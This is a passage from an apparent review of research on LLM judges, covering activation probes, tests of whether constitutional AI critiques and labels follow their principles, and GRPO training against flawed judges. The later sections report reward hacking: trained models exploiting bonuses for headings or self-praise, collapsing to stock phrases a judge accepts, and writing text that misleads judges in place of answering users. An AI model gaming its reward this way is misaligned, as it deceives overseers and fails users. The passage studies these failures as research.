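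Testing a probe on data unlike its training data is more informative. Maiya and colleagues trained probes only on LLMBar's ordinary items, so the probes couldn't have learned the tricks in the adversarial items from the labels. With Llama 3.1 70B, performance fell less with the probes than with ordinary prompting on all but one adversarial subset. By contrast, a probe that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on LLMBar's adversarial items transferred poorly to RewardBench 2, losing 29 points. Much of what it had learned was probably specific to LLMBar.

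### Reading a preference without labels

Maiya and colleagues also developed a probe that doesn't need to know which answers are better. They give the model each pair twice, once followed by a statement that choice 1 is better and once by a statement that choice 2 is better. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations at the end of the two prompts, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their averages over all pairs, they calculate

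d = (h₁ − μ₁) − (h₂ − μ₂).

Subtracting the averages removes the general effect of writing "1" or "2". The method then finds the direction along which d varies most and uses each pair's position along it as the model's preference. The calculation doesn't show which end of the direction means choice 1 is better, so that has to be determined separately.

This method beat ordinary prompting in all but one of their comparisons, which covered four model families with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. The direction also transferred well. For Llama 3.1 70B, directions found on five other datasets all scored 0.76 on a set of news summaries. Probes trained with labels on the same five datasets scored between 0.58 and 0.77, which suggests that some had learned rules specific to their training data. Feldhus and colleagues similarly report that, without further training, a single direction from the shared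 evaluator recovered the signal that a supervised probe found.

Reading the activations without labels largely answers the objection that the probe learned from labels what a good answer looks like. But the strongest pattern in the activations could be one of the model's biases rather than a judgment of quality. The prompts also include a claim about which choice is better, and Maiya and colleagues suggest that the activations may reflect whether the model agrees with that claim, not how it evaluates two answers when asked to choose. In that case, the probe would be reading a second judgment, not one that the model left out of its original verdict.

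Finding unexpressed information doesn't always require a probe. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had judges rate answers from 1 to 10, then replaced each written rating with the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. This raised average accuracy on ten sets of preference pairs from 74% to 80% for Phi-4 and from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. The judges' probabilities distinguished between answers more finely than their whole-number ratings did.

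The method lowered Qwen3 14B's accuracy from 74% to 64%, but a probe on the model's activations reached 78%. Girrbach and colleagues got the same average from a probe trained without human ratings, using stronger models' answers as good examples and weaker models' answers as bad ones. That probe could have learned to recognise the stronger models' style, so avoiding human labels doesn't by itself make a reading trustworthy.

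Their results also conflict with those of *Opening LLM Judges*. On JudgeBench, the probes for Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 scored between 88% and 90%, whereas Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes averaged about 54%, no better than the judges' verdicts. The studies used different prompts, training data and sets of judges, but it isn't clear which of these differences explains the gap.

### When a change of wording reverses the verdict

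The clearest evidence of an unexpressed judgment comes from models that contradict themselves when the question changes. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether each of their own answers to questions from four datasets was correct, and then whether it was incorrect.

Their basic probe is a direction w, the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.815 with the ordinary question but fell to 0.650 with the negated one. To repair it, Jang and colleagues compared activations for the same answer under different instructions. Since the answer was the same, the differences had to come from the instructions. They collected the main directions of these differences, typically about eight, in a matrix E and removed them from the probe:

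w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w,

where I is the identity matrix. The repaired probe scored 0.802 with the negated question, although they hadn't used that question to find E. On separate tests of entailment and safety, the same repair raised the AUROC from about 0.5 to 0.827 and 0.891.

In this version, w still comes from benchmark labels, so only E is label-free. In another version, Jang and colleagues fitted w to the model's own yes-or-no verdicts on the ordinary question, so the probe used no benchmark labels. They then applied the probe to activations from the negated question. It predicted the model's verdict on the ordinary question with a median AUROC of 0.924, and the model's verdict on the negated question with a median AUROC of 0.675.

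On MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B's answers to the two questions expressed the same judgment only 29% of the time. Where they conflicted, the probe's AUROC for the original verdict was 0.977, so the model's activations still indicated its original judgment when it gave the opposite verdict. This fits the proposal that a shared evaluator forms a judgment and other components turn it into an answer.

This result avoids the objection that the labels supplied the knowledge, but it supports a narrower conclusion because the probe learned to reproduce the model's ordinary verdicts, including any mistakes. If a judge normally approves every long answer, the probe will reproduce that preference. The probe can show that a change of wording prevented a judge from expressing its usual judgment, but not that the judge's activations contained a more accurate one.

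Jang and colleagues also tested whether their original direction w could influence verdicts. Moving the activations along w from one standard deviation below their normal value to one above raised the share of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points. Random directions had almost no effect. This goes further than showing that w can be decoded, but it doesn't show that natural differences along w determine the model's verdicts.

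A label-free direction could also help explain why a judge misses errors. Researchers could find the direction on ordinary pairs, then apply it to original and damaged answers that the judge scores equally. If the readings are consistently better for the originals, and harmless edits don't produce the same difference, the judge has probably registered the errors without using them in its scores.

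## Whether critiques and preference labels in constitutional AI follow the text and the principle

Constitutional AI uses a model's critiques to revise harmful answers and its preference labels to train the reward model. Both steps assume that the model reads the answer and applies the principle in its prompt. Bai and colleagues published some evidence on this assumption with the original method in December 2022, and later studies have tested other parts of it.

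### One answer, four critiques

In an example from the 2022 paper, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. A 52-billion-parameter model recommends going when the store is busy and taking small items, such as candy and batteries. Its first critique correctly faults the response for giving practical advice on committing a crime. Its first revision advises against stealing and suggests assistance programs and food banks.

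The later critiques are worse. In the second, the model calls the revised answer "perfect" but still rewrites it slightly. In the third, it criticizes the answer for not mentioning that theft is illegal, although the answer already does. In the fourth, it suggests that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although there are no children in the conversation, and the final revision no longer mentions the law.

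The fourth round suggests that a critique can be wrong about the answer and still shape the revision. In the second round, the answer changed although the critique included no request for changes. A critique's accuracy is therefore a separate question from its influence on the revision.

Bai and colleagues judged from reading samples, without measuring an error rate, that this model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. They also found that the first revision still usually removed most of the harmful content, and that later revisions made only minor improvements.

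### Revising without a critique

Bai and colleagues also had the model revise its answer without writing a critique first. They scored both kinds of revision with a reward model trained on human comparisons of harmlessness. Revisions that followed a critique scored higher in small models but only slightly higher in large ones, a difference that Bai and colleagues didn't consider noticeable. They kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

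That reason depends on the critique having influenced the revision, and these results don't show whether it did. The revision request already included an instruction to remove all harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content. A model that followed that instruction and ignored its critique would still produce a much better answer, so a better answer isn't evidence that the critique was accurate or that the model used it.

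Similar average scores also don't prove that the critiques had no effect. If accurate critiques raised half the scores by 0.4 and inaccurate ones lowered the other half by 0.4, the average would stay the same. And a harmlessness score doesn't measure some kinds of damage, such as the loss of accurate legal information in the grocery example.

The number of principles made little difference to harmlessness scores. This result is almost no evidence about whether the model used the principles, because many of the 16 were near-duplicates that described harm in general terms. Scores would be similar whether the model used all the principles or ignored them. Bai and colleagues kept all 16 because they expected them to produce more varied revisions, which help in the later reinforcement learning.

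### How a judgment becomes a label

On 438 test comparisons, the probabilities used as preference labels were fairly close to how often the judge was right. But a judge that ignores the principle can also be well calibrated if its general preferences between answers usually agree with the principle.

The prompt also included worked examples of the labelling task, each with its own principle. A judge could learn from these examples to pick the less harmful answer, and then pay little attention to the principle for the pair it is labelling.

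Bai and colleagues also tried having the judge reason step by step before choosing. The reasoning usually made the choice explicit, so the probability that followed was close to 0% or 100%. Training on these labels made the final model's responses more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly, and limiting them to 40–60% helped more.

Without the limit, a label of 0.99 would train the reward model toward a score gap of 4.6, far more than the 0.41 that a label of 0.6 produces. After clamping, a flagrantly harmful answer and a mildly harmful one can both get a label of 0.4 against alternatives labeled 0.6, so a single label no longer shows the difference between them, even if the judge distinguished them carefully.

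### Three exchanges

Researchers can test whether each step uses its inputs by swapping one input at a time: the judged answer, the principle or the critique. In a hypothetical example, answer A is a long, polite refusal and answer B is a short reply with harmful advice. The judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when the principle is to choose the less harmful answer. For the critique, suppose an answer contains harmful advice and an insult, but the critique mentions only one of them.

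| Exchange | What to measure | Before | After, if the model uses the input | After, if it ignores the input | Step tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make B harmless, same length | Probability for A | 0.9 | About 0.5 | 0.9 | Preference label |
| Ask for the more harmful answer | Probability for A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Preference label |
| Ask for the more concise answer | Probability for A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Preference label |
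| Remove the harmful advice from an answer | Critiques that complain of harmful advice | 95% | 5% | 95% | Critique |
| Criticise the insult, not the advice | Revisions that remove the advice | 90% | 40% | 90% | Revision |

The rate in the last row need not fall to zero, because a good model will often fix a fault that nobody has mentioned. The critique's influence is the difference between 90% and 40%. As with other perturbation tests, each exchange needs a plain repeat and a harmless rewording for comparison.

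### Exchanging the answer

Bagaria and colleagues ran the first exchange in the test described earlier. Qwen2.5 7B reversed its verdict as expected on only 37.7% of 493 pairs of medical answers. It passed both answers on 107 pairs and failed both on 112. On the remaining 88, it passed the answer meant to violate the criterion and failed the other one.

Those 88 pairs complicate the conclusion that the judge wasn't responding to the answers. A judge that ignored the answers and had no randomness would never change its verdict on the same prompt. But the paper lists a temperature of 1 for all model queries, which adds randomness to the output, so Qwen might have given different verdicts even on identical input.

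A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would reverse its verdict in the expected direction on 25% of pairs, reverse it in the wrong direction on 25%, and give the same verdict both times on 50%. Qwen's figures were 37.7%, 17.8% and 44.4%. (The paper gives the last figure as 39.6%, but its counts add up to 44.4%.) Qwen therefore seems to have used the answers, but not reliably. Running each prompt twice would have shown how much of the other results was noise.

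These percentages don't carry over directly to constitutional AI. Qwen2.5 7B is a small chat model, and whether an answer meets a medical criterion can depend on a single detail. Bai and colleagues used judges with up to 52 billion parameters to compare answers to provocative prompts, where one answer may be obviously worse.

### Changing the principle

Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The judge reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of 1,000 answers written by Gemma 7B and 32.2% of those written by Llama 3.1 8B. These low rates may not be strong evidence that the judge ignored the criterion, because when its verdict stayed the same, it had nearly always decided that the answer failed both the original criterion and its reverse. This happened on 82.4% of all the Gemma answers and 64.7% of all the Llama ones. The judge decided that the answer satisfied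 both on only 0.8% and 3.1%.

An answer can correctly fail both a criterion and its reversed version. For example, if one criterion requires the right starting dose of a drug and the other requires a wrong dose, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. The verdict has to change only if the second criterion is an exact negation, such as "does not give the right starting dose". Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversed criteria by hand, but criteria like the wrong-dose one could have passed the check. The true rate of evaluation errors may therefore be far lower than the reported figures.

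They also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. This is a partial-input baseline like those in natural language inference, and it has the same limitation. Some criteria are harder to satisfy, so even a judge that reads every answer carefully would fail more answers under them.

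Newer judges clearly respond to a change in the rules. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges decide whether AI agents had behaved safely under a written policy. They replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. Separately, they reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three human annotators confirmed. They also repeated the original prompt to measure how often verdicts changed at random. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

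| Judge | Strict to lenient | Equivalent rewording, beyond plain repeats | Plain repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0 | −0.8 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0 | 3.6 | 0.7 |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe. The smallest effect of the lenient policy was 32%, while the largest effect of any type of equivalent rewording was 10.4%. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to mere rewording as to real changes. They also report that 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's changed verdicts were unreasonable, but those changes could be random, since rewording changed no more of its verdicts than repeating the evaluation without rewording did.

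It is less clear whether the right verdicts changed. People had labelled each case under both a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues drew half their sample from cases where the two labels differed. If the 200 cases in this test kept that balance, about half of the verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek changed considerably more than half of them, and Claude Haiku considerably fewer.

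A judge could also pass this test without applying the policy's specific rules. It could judge how dangerous the behaviour was overall, then raise its threshold for "unsafe" whenever the policy sounded lenient. Replacing "less harmful" with "more concise" would be a better test, because a general impression of danger would not help the judge assess length.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) provides evidence that judges don't rely only on the definitions in a rubric. It kept the description of each score level but reversed the numbers, then converted the scores back to the original scale. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same scores, apart from random variation. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement never rose above that baseline, and it fell for judges such as GPT-4o mini. Some judges therefore seem to treat a high number as good even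 when the rubric defines it as bad.

### Specific and general principles

The test closest to constitutional AI itself comes from Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had a model with 175 billion parameters compare answers to questions about five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. The model compared the same answers twice, once under principles written for each trait and once under nine general principles about what is best for humanity. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set of labels.

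The two reward models differed only in the principles used to train them, so the comparison was controlled. On some traits, the general-principle model was nearly as good at preferring harmless answers as the specific-principle model. On statements about an AI's right to its own identity, the general-principle model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. But it did better than the specific-principle model on two broader tests, one of harmlessness and one that also covered helpfulness and honesty.

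Apart from chance differences between training runs, the gaps must come from the principles, so the labels depended on them at least somewhat. The near-ties are less informative because a desire for power is bad under both sets of principles, and a judge that read neither would probably rate it poorly too. Because the comparison is between reward models, we also can't tell from it how many individual labels changed.

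Lee and colleagues (2023) changed the instructions in a similar way. Their short version essentially asked which response was better, while their detailed version resembled the guidelines that human raters usually receive. With the detailed version, agreement with people rose from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries and from 69.4% to 70.1% on harmlessness, but fell from 67.8% to 67.6% on helpfulness.

These small changes could mean that the judge ignored the extra detail or that it did not need it to do the task. Many labels could also have changed with little effect on overall agreement. If the detailed instruction corrected 10% of the labels and introduced errors in another 10%, agreement would stay the same. Comparing the two sets of labels directly would show how many changed.

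### Why a reversed principle can mislead

A safety-trained model may understand a request for the more harmful answer but decline to follow it, which complicates what seems like the cleanest test. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write an answer, rate it against a list of principles, and then criticise and revise it if any rating fell below 3 out of 5. When they replaced the harmlessness principle with a harmfulness principle on 500 provocative prompts, the average harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68.

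A model that hadn't read the principle would also have stayed harmless. But Bell and colleagues noticed that the tone became more combative and that the model refused 12% of the requests. It had apparently registered the new principle without complying with it. (The paper gives exactly 4.68 for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in this condition, so the precise figure may be an error.)

Unusual but harmless principles make a better test, because a model won't satisfy them by accident just by using general good sense. One principle that Bell and colleagues used requires a historical parallel from a non-Western context. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4.1 mini scored an average of 1.68 for following a set of 12 such principles when the prompt left them out, and 4.55 when the prompt included them. GPT-4.1 did the scoring. It agreed with people about whether a response violated one of these principles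 81% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

This is strong evidence that a model can use principles it wouldn't have followed by default. But it concerns writing answers, and judging them may be different. An equivalent test would give a judge two equally harmless answers, only one of which contained the historical parallel.

### Whether revisions depend on critiques

Adding critique and revision to this process helped further. Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses violated 47.3% of the 12 principles on average before revision and 13.3% afterwards. For GPT-4.1 mini, the rate fell from 7.7% to 3.5%. But the revision prompt repeated the principles and included the model's own ratings, so the second attempt might have been better even without a critique.

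Bell and colleagues also found a possible weakness in the ratings. They trained GPT-4.1 mini on its own revised answers, which raised its average score from 1.68 to 4.60 when the prompt contained no principles. But putting models trained this way back into the full process could make the results worse. One explanation they suggest is that the trained models had learned to mention principles by name without really following them, so their self-ratings missed the violations. If so, the ratings depended on stock phrasing rather than the substance of the answers. Bell and colleagues didn't check this, but removing the principles' names from the answers would be a simple test.

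JustAI, a French company, has tested much more specific principles. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) had a model sort 1,000 adversarial prompts into five categories, such as fraud and violence. Another model then answered each prompt, criticised its answer according to the relevant articles of the penal code, and revised it once. For comparison, the same model criticised and revised its answers four times using the principles from 2022. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful.

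| Model | Original answer | After four rounds with the 2022 principles | After one round with legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6 | 29.5 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.3 | 14.9 | 5.0 |

The legal version did better in all three models, but the legal articles may not be the reason. Its revision request also banned anything that could encourage harm, even indirectly or in fiction, and that ban alone could account for much of the improvement. Giving the models articles from the wrong category, with the same request, would test whether they used the law.

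Both 2026 papers describe checks on their judges. Bell and colleagues compared their scores with ratings from 50 people. Delage and colleagues checked the categories of 278 prompts by hand, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a second judge, and regularly read the judges' reasoning. These checks can catch a bad category or a bad final score, but they can't detect when the model ignored a critique.

The best evidence that critiques can influence revisions comes from Kumar and colleagues' experiments with judges that lacked the relevant material. Revisions based on those judges' complaints met fewer requirements than revisions written without feedback, so the models must have used the complaints. Those experiments compared uninformed feedback with none, and Bai and colleagues compared a model's own critiques with none. Neither comparison included critiques written for a different answer.

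In constitutional AI, a model given a mismatched critique can ignore it and still fix the answer if the revision request lists every kind of harm. A neutral request, such as "revise the answer in light of the critique", would better show whether the critique affects the revision. Researchers could then repeat the test with the original request to find out how much the critique contributes in the method developers actually use.

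### Feedback that is wrong but useful

Preference labels can train a good model even when some of them are wrong. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 60% of the time and its mistakes are random. Over many similar pairs, the average label for the better answer is 0.6, so the reward model learns to score it higher. It can then rank new answers correctly more often than the judge did.

Lee and colleagues' results fit this. When the order of two summaries was swapped, their smallest judge, PaLM 2 XS, chose the same position both times for 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest, PaLM 2 L. The small judge agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs and the large one on 78.0%. Yet human raters preferred the summaries of a model trained with the small judge's labels to those of the untrained model 68% of the time. With the large judge's labels, the figure was 71%, a difference that could be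 due to chance. After a correction for length, both figures were 59%.

The small judge did so well partly because Lee and colleagues averaged its probabilities over both orders. If it gives the first answer 0.9 whichever answer comes first, the average label is 0.5, which favours neither. The pair is then wasted, but it doesn't train the reward model to prefer the worse answer. If the labels on those 56% of pairs were right half the time, the labels on the other 44% must have been right about 79% of the time to give 62.7% overall.

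Averaging over both answer orders can't remove a bias toward a property of the answer, such as its length, because the longer answer is longer in either order. Such a bias becomes part of the reward because, unlike random mistakes, it doesn't cancel out over many labels. Mistakes can also be concentrated in certain kinds of request. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that AI labels agreed strongly with human preferences on some categories of prompt but were notably deficient on others, even after corrections for position bias.

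A general sense of harm may also be enough to make an assistant harmless. For each task, Lee and colleagues produced the training labels with the prompt whose labels best matched people's judgments. For harmlessness, that was the short instruction with two worked examples. People rated 88% of the resulting model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for a model trained on human feedback and 64% for the untrained model.

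Kundu and colleagues reached a similar result with reinforcement learning. They trained one model on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels based on the good of humanity. It was nearly as harmless as a model trained with the 2022 principles, although none of its reward model's labels were aimed at ordinary kinds of harm. If the only goal is a harmless assistant, it may not matter much whether the judge applied the exact wording of a principle.

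Whether the judge follows the principles matters especially to someone who wants to control the assistant by editing them. Bai and colleagues aimed partly to make training goals readable by writing them as a short list instead of leaving them implicit in tens of thousands of human labels. If the judge applies the same idea of harm whatever the list contains, the list doesn't describe the training goal. They found that rewording principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to improve the model's behaviour, but this was an informal impression.

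*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones. Those human labels would be most useful for checking a constitution on pairs where the principle favours one answer and a general sense of harm favours the other. On all other pairs, a judge can agree with people perfectly without reading the principle.

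## What training on a judge that ignores content does to a model

A fault in a judge can change very few of its verdicts on a benchmark and still determine most of what a model learns from that judge. This is clearest in training methods that compare several answers to the same question.

### What is left after subtracting the average

In the original constitutional AI, the judge's labels trained a reward model. Many newer systems use the judge's scores directly as the reward, often with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one question, the judge scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

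Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where rᵢ is the answer's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a judge ignores the substance of the answers, so that its score is

r(x, y) = a(x) + b·s(y).

The first term depends only on the question. In the second, s is a surface feature, such as the number of headings, and b is the number of points the judge adds for each one. All the answers in a group share a question, so subtracting the mean removes a(x):

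rᵢ − μ = b(sᵢ − s̄).

The standard deviation of the scores is b times the standard deviation of the feature, σₛ. Dividing by it therefore removes b as well:

Aᵢ = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ.

Only the surface feature is left for the model to learn from, and the size of the judge's preference no longer matters.

For example, suppose four equally wrong answers score 3, 3, 3 and 4, and the last gets its extra point only for its headings. The mean is 3.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are −0.58 three times and +1.73. If the last answer had scored 3.1 instead of 4, the advantages would be the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores.

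If all four answers score 3, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often with right-or-wrong rewards. Bay and Yearick calculate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) that, with eight answers per question on a large set of maths problems, all the answers would get the same reward in 44% of groups. A judge that gives every answer the same score therefore wastes computing time but does little harm. A judge that slightly prefers headings does more damage, although it seems better at telling answers apart.

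Some variants of GRPO skip the division by σ. The advantages in the example are then −0.25 and +0.75 with the full extra point, and a tenth as large with the smaller one. The model still learns to add headings, but a small preference for them has only a small effect. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that skipping the division helped when rewards came from a noisy reward model. A Llama 3.1 8B model's score on a creative writing benchmark, judged by GPT-4o, rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. On maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.

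*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that subtracting the group's average score doesn't remove random errors either. If a judge's scores have a random error of 0.3 points, an answer that is truly 0.25 points better than the average of its group of four has about a 17% chance of getting a negative advantage. As with preference labels, random errors partly cancel out, but a consistent preference for headings doesn't.

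### Why a small fault can take over

Most judges respond to content, so a more realistic formula is r = a(x) + q(y) + b·s(y), where q is the quality of the answer. Suppose that on a benchmark, the variation in scores due to quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the variation due to headings is independent of it and has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The judge's scores then have a correlation of 0.98 with quality, and most developers would be very happy with that.

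GRPO compares answers within a group that all come from the same model, so they are likely to be closer in quality than answers from different models. If quality varies by only 0.1 within a group while headings still contribute 0.2, headings account for 80% of the variation in scores. Irrelevant details had the most influence on verdicts in close calls like these.

Training also changes the answers that the judge scores. A model can learn to put headings in every answer more easily than it can learn to improve quality. It may eventually write answers unlike any in the benchmark, and nobody has measured the judge's accuracy on those.

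Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built almost exactly this kind of reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Qwen3.5 27B scored answers against a rubric, and a second copy of the model checked for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise of the answer itself. The reward was the rubric score, plus 0.5 if the feature was present. They trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on instruction-following and medical questions, using four features for each type of question.

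In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. Its total reward kept rising while the rubric score fell or levelled off, a pattern known as reward hacking. Performance on separate tests also suffered. On HealthBench, the benchmark of medical conversations, the original model scored 42.8, a model trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1.

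The other two runs showed no reward hacking, possibly because the model rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance. This fits the formula, since a feature that no answer in the group has can't affect any advantage. In the six runs with reward hacking, it began between steps 68 and 478. On each set of questions, it began earlier for features that tended to appear in good answers at the start of training. A bonus for such a feature is also harder to notice at first, because it mostly goes to good answers.

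### A run that collapsed

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, found by accident in a July 2025 experiment that trained Qwen2.5 7B on 30,000 questions. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, had the correct answer in its prompt and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it.

The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Of its answers to 5,000 new questions, none contained an attempt at a solution, and 94% were the same stock phrase. The judge still accepted about 90% of the answers. The run used a different algorithm from GRPO, but any method that makes rewarded answers more likely could have the same result.

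Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten very short responses that contained no answer. The false-positive rate is the share of these responses that a judge accepted. The worst case is the highest rate for any single response on any one set. The last column shows each judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Average false positives (%) | Worst case (%) | Kappa with people |
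|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a judge | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| Same, with added negative examples | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |

Some of the stronger judges had very low rates on particular question sets. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.7% on general-knowledge questions but 28.2% on competition maths, where o1 averaged 0.4%.

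Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted more than four times as many empty responses. The agreement test couldn't reveal this difference because it used real attempts at the questions. When a judge will be used to train a model, its worst case is also more informative than its average, because the model only has to find one response that the judge wrongly accepts.

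### Adding negative examples

To fix the fault, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 judged answers. They had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each, which typically restates the task without solving it, and labelled these sentences as wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and 32B on all 180,000 examples and made sure that these included none of the ten test responses.

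The resulting 7B judge accepted almost none of the empty responses. It also agreed with people at a kappa of 0.90, so it hadn't become stricter about everything. The 32B version averaged 0.8% false positives, with a kappa of 0.87.

However, the added negative examples account for only a small part of the improvement. The second-to-last row of the table shows a judge trained from the same starting model on only the original 160,000 examples. With that training alone, the average fell from 12.6% to 1.1%. The negative examples mainly lowered the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

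The test responses were also similar to the fragments, as both were short and contained no answer. They did not test whether the repaired judge would reject a long, confident, wrong solution. Training another model against the judge would be a harder test than a fixed list of responses, because it could expose weaknesses that nobody had thought to test.

Having the judge reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts was less reliable. It lowered the average for Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5 7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

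### Hiding the question from the judge

Removing the question from the prompt had a much larger effect. Qwen2.5 72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 54.0% to zero on competition maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution, rather than the one they were supposed to mark, with the reference answer. They had occasionally seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this. Such a judge would use the question and the reference answer properly but ignore the judged text. If the question were hidden, the judge couldn't solve the problem itself.

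This can't explain every case, because Llama 3 8B accepted 82% of the empty responses to competition problems, few of which a model of that size could have solved. Hiding the question is also an option only when the judge has a reference answer and can interpret it without the question. Zhao and colleagues recommend hiding the question for maths but advise caution elsewhere.

### Judges that reason before scoring

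*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether judges that write out their reasoning are better for training models on tasks with no reference answer. The reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller judges, based on Qwen3, on those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first.

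Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. Liu and colleagues had the reference judge score the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. For some of the small judges, the table shows how well they agreed with the reference judge before this training (Krippendorff's alpha) and how the models they trained performed.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge | Final scores from reference judge |
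|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 0.851 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.859 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 0.893 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement on a fixed set of answers was one of the failures, so agreement did not predict the results of training. Nearly all the models ended up with close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. When that judge didn't reason, the scores the models received from the reference judge rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

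The models in the last two rows seemed successful until Liu and colleagues read their answers. In the roughly 100 answers they inspected from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge, the model consistently wrote text that misled judges into giving high scores instead of doing what users asked. They rewrote the reference judge's prompt several times to counter this, but none of the changes worked.

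The model's approach also misled a different judge. With GPT-4.1 judging, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

Part of the explanation may be that the successful small judges had learned to reason like the reference judge. If they also learned its weaknesses, a model that found a way to mislead a small judge would mislead the reference judge too. That wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 was also misled, unless it shares those weaknesses with the reference judge, which is also an OpenAI model. Whatever the cause, a rising score from a second judge doesn't prove that the answers are improving.

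### Stronger judges and more detailed rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, in the same training set-up. In May 2026, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria, using one judge or the other to provide the reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, checked the results.

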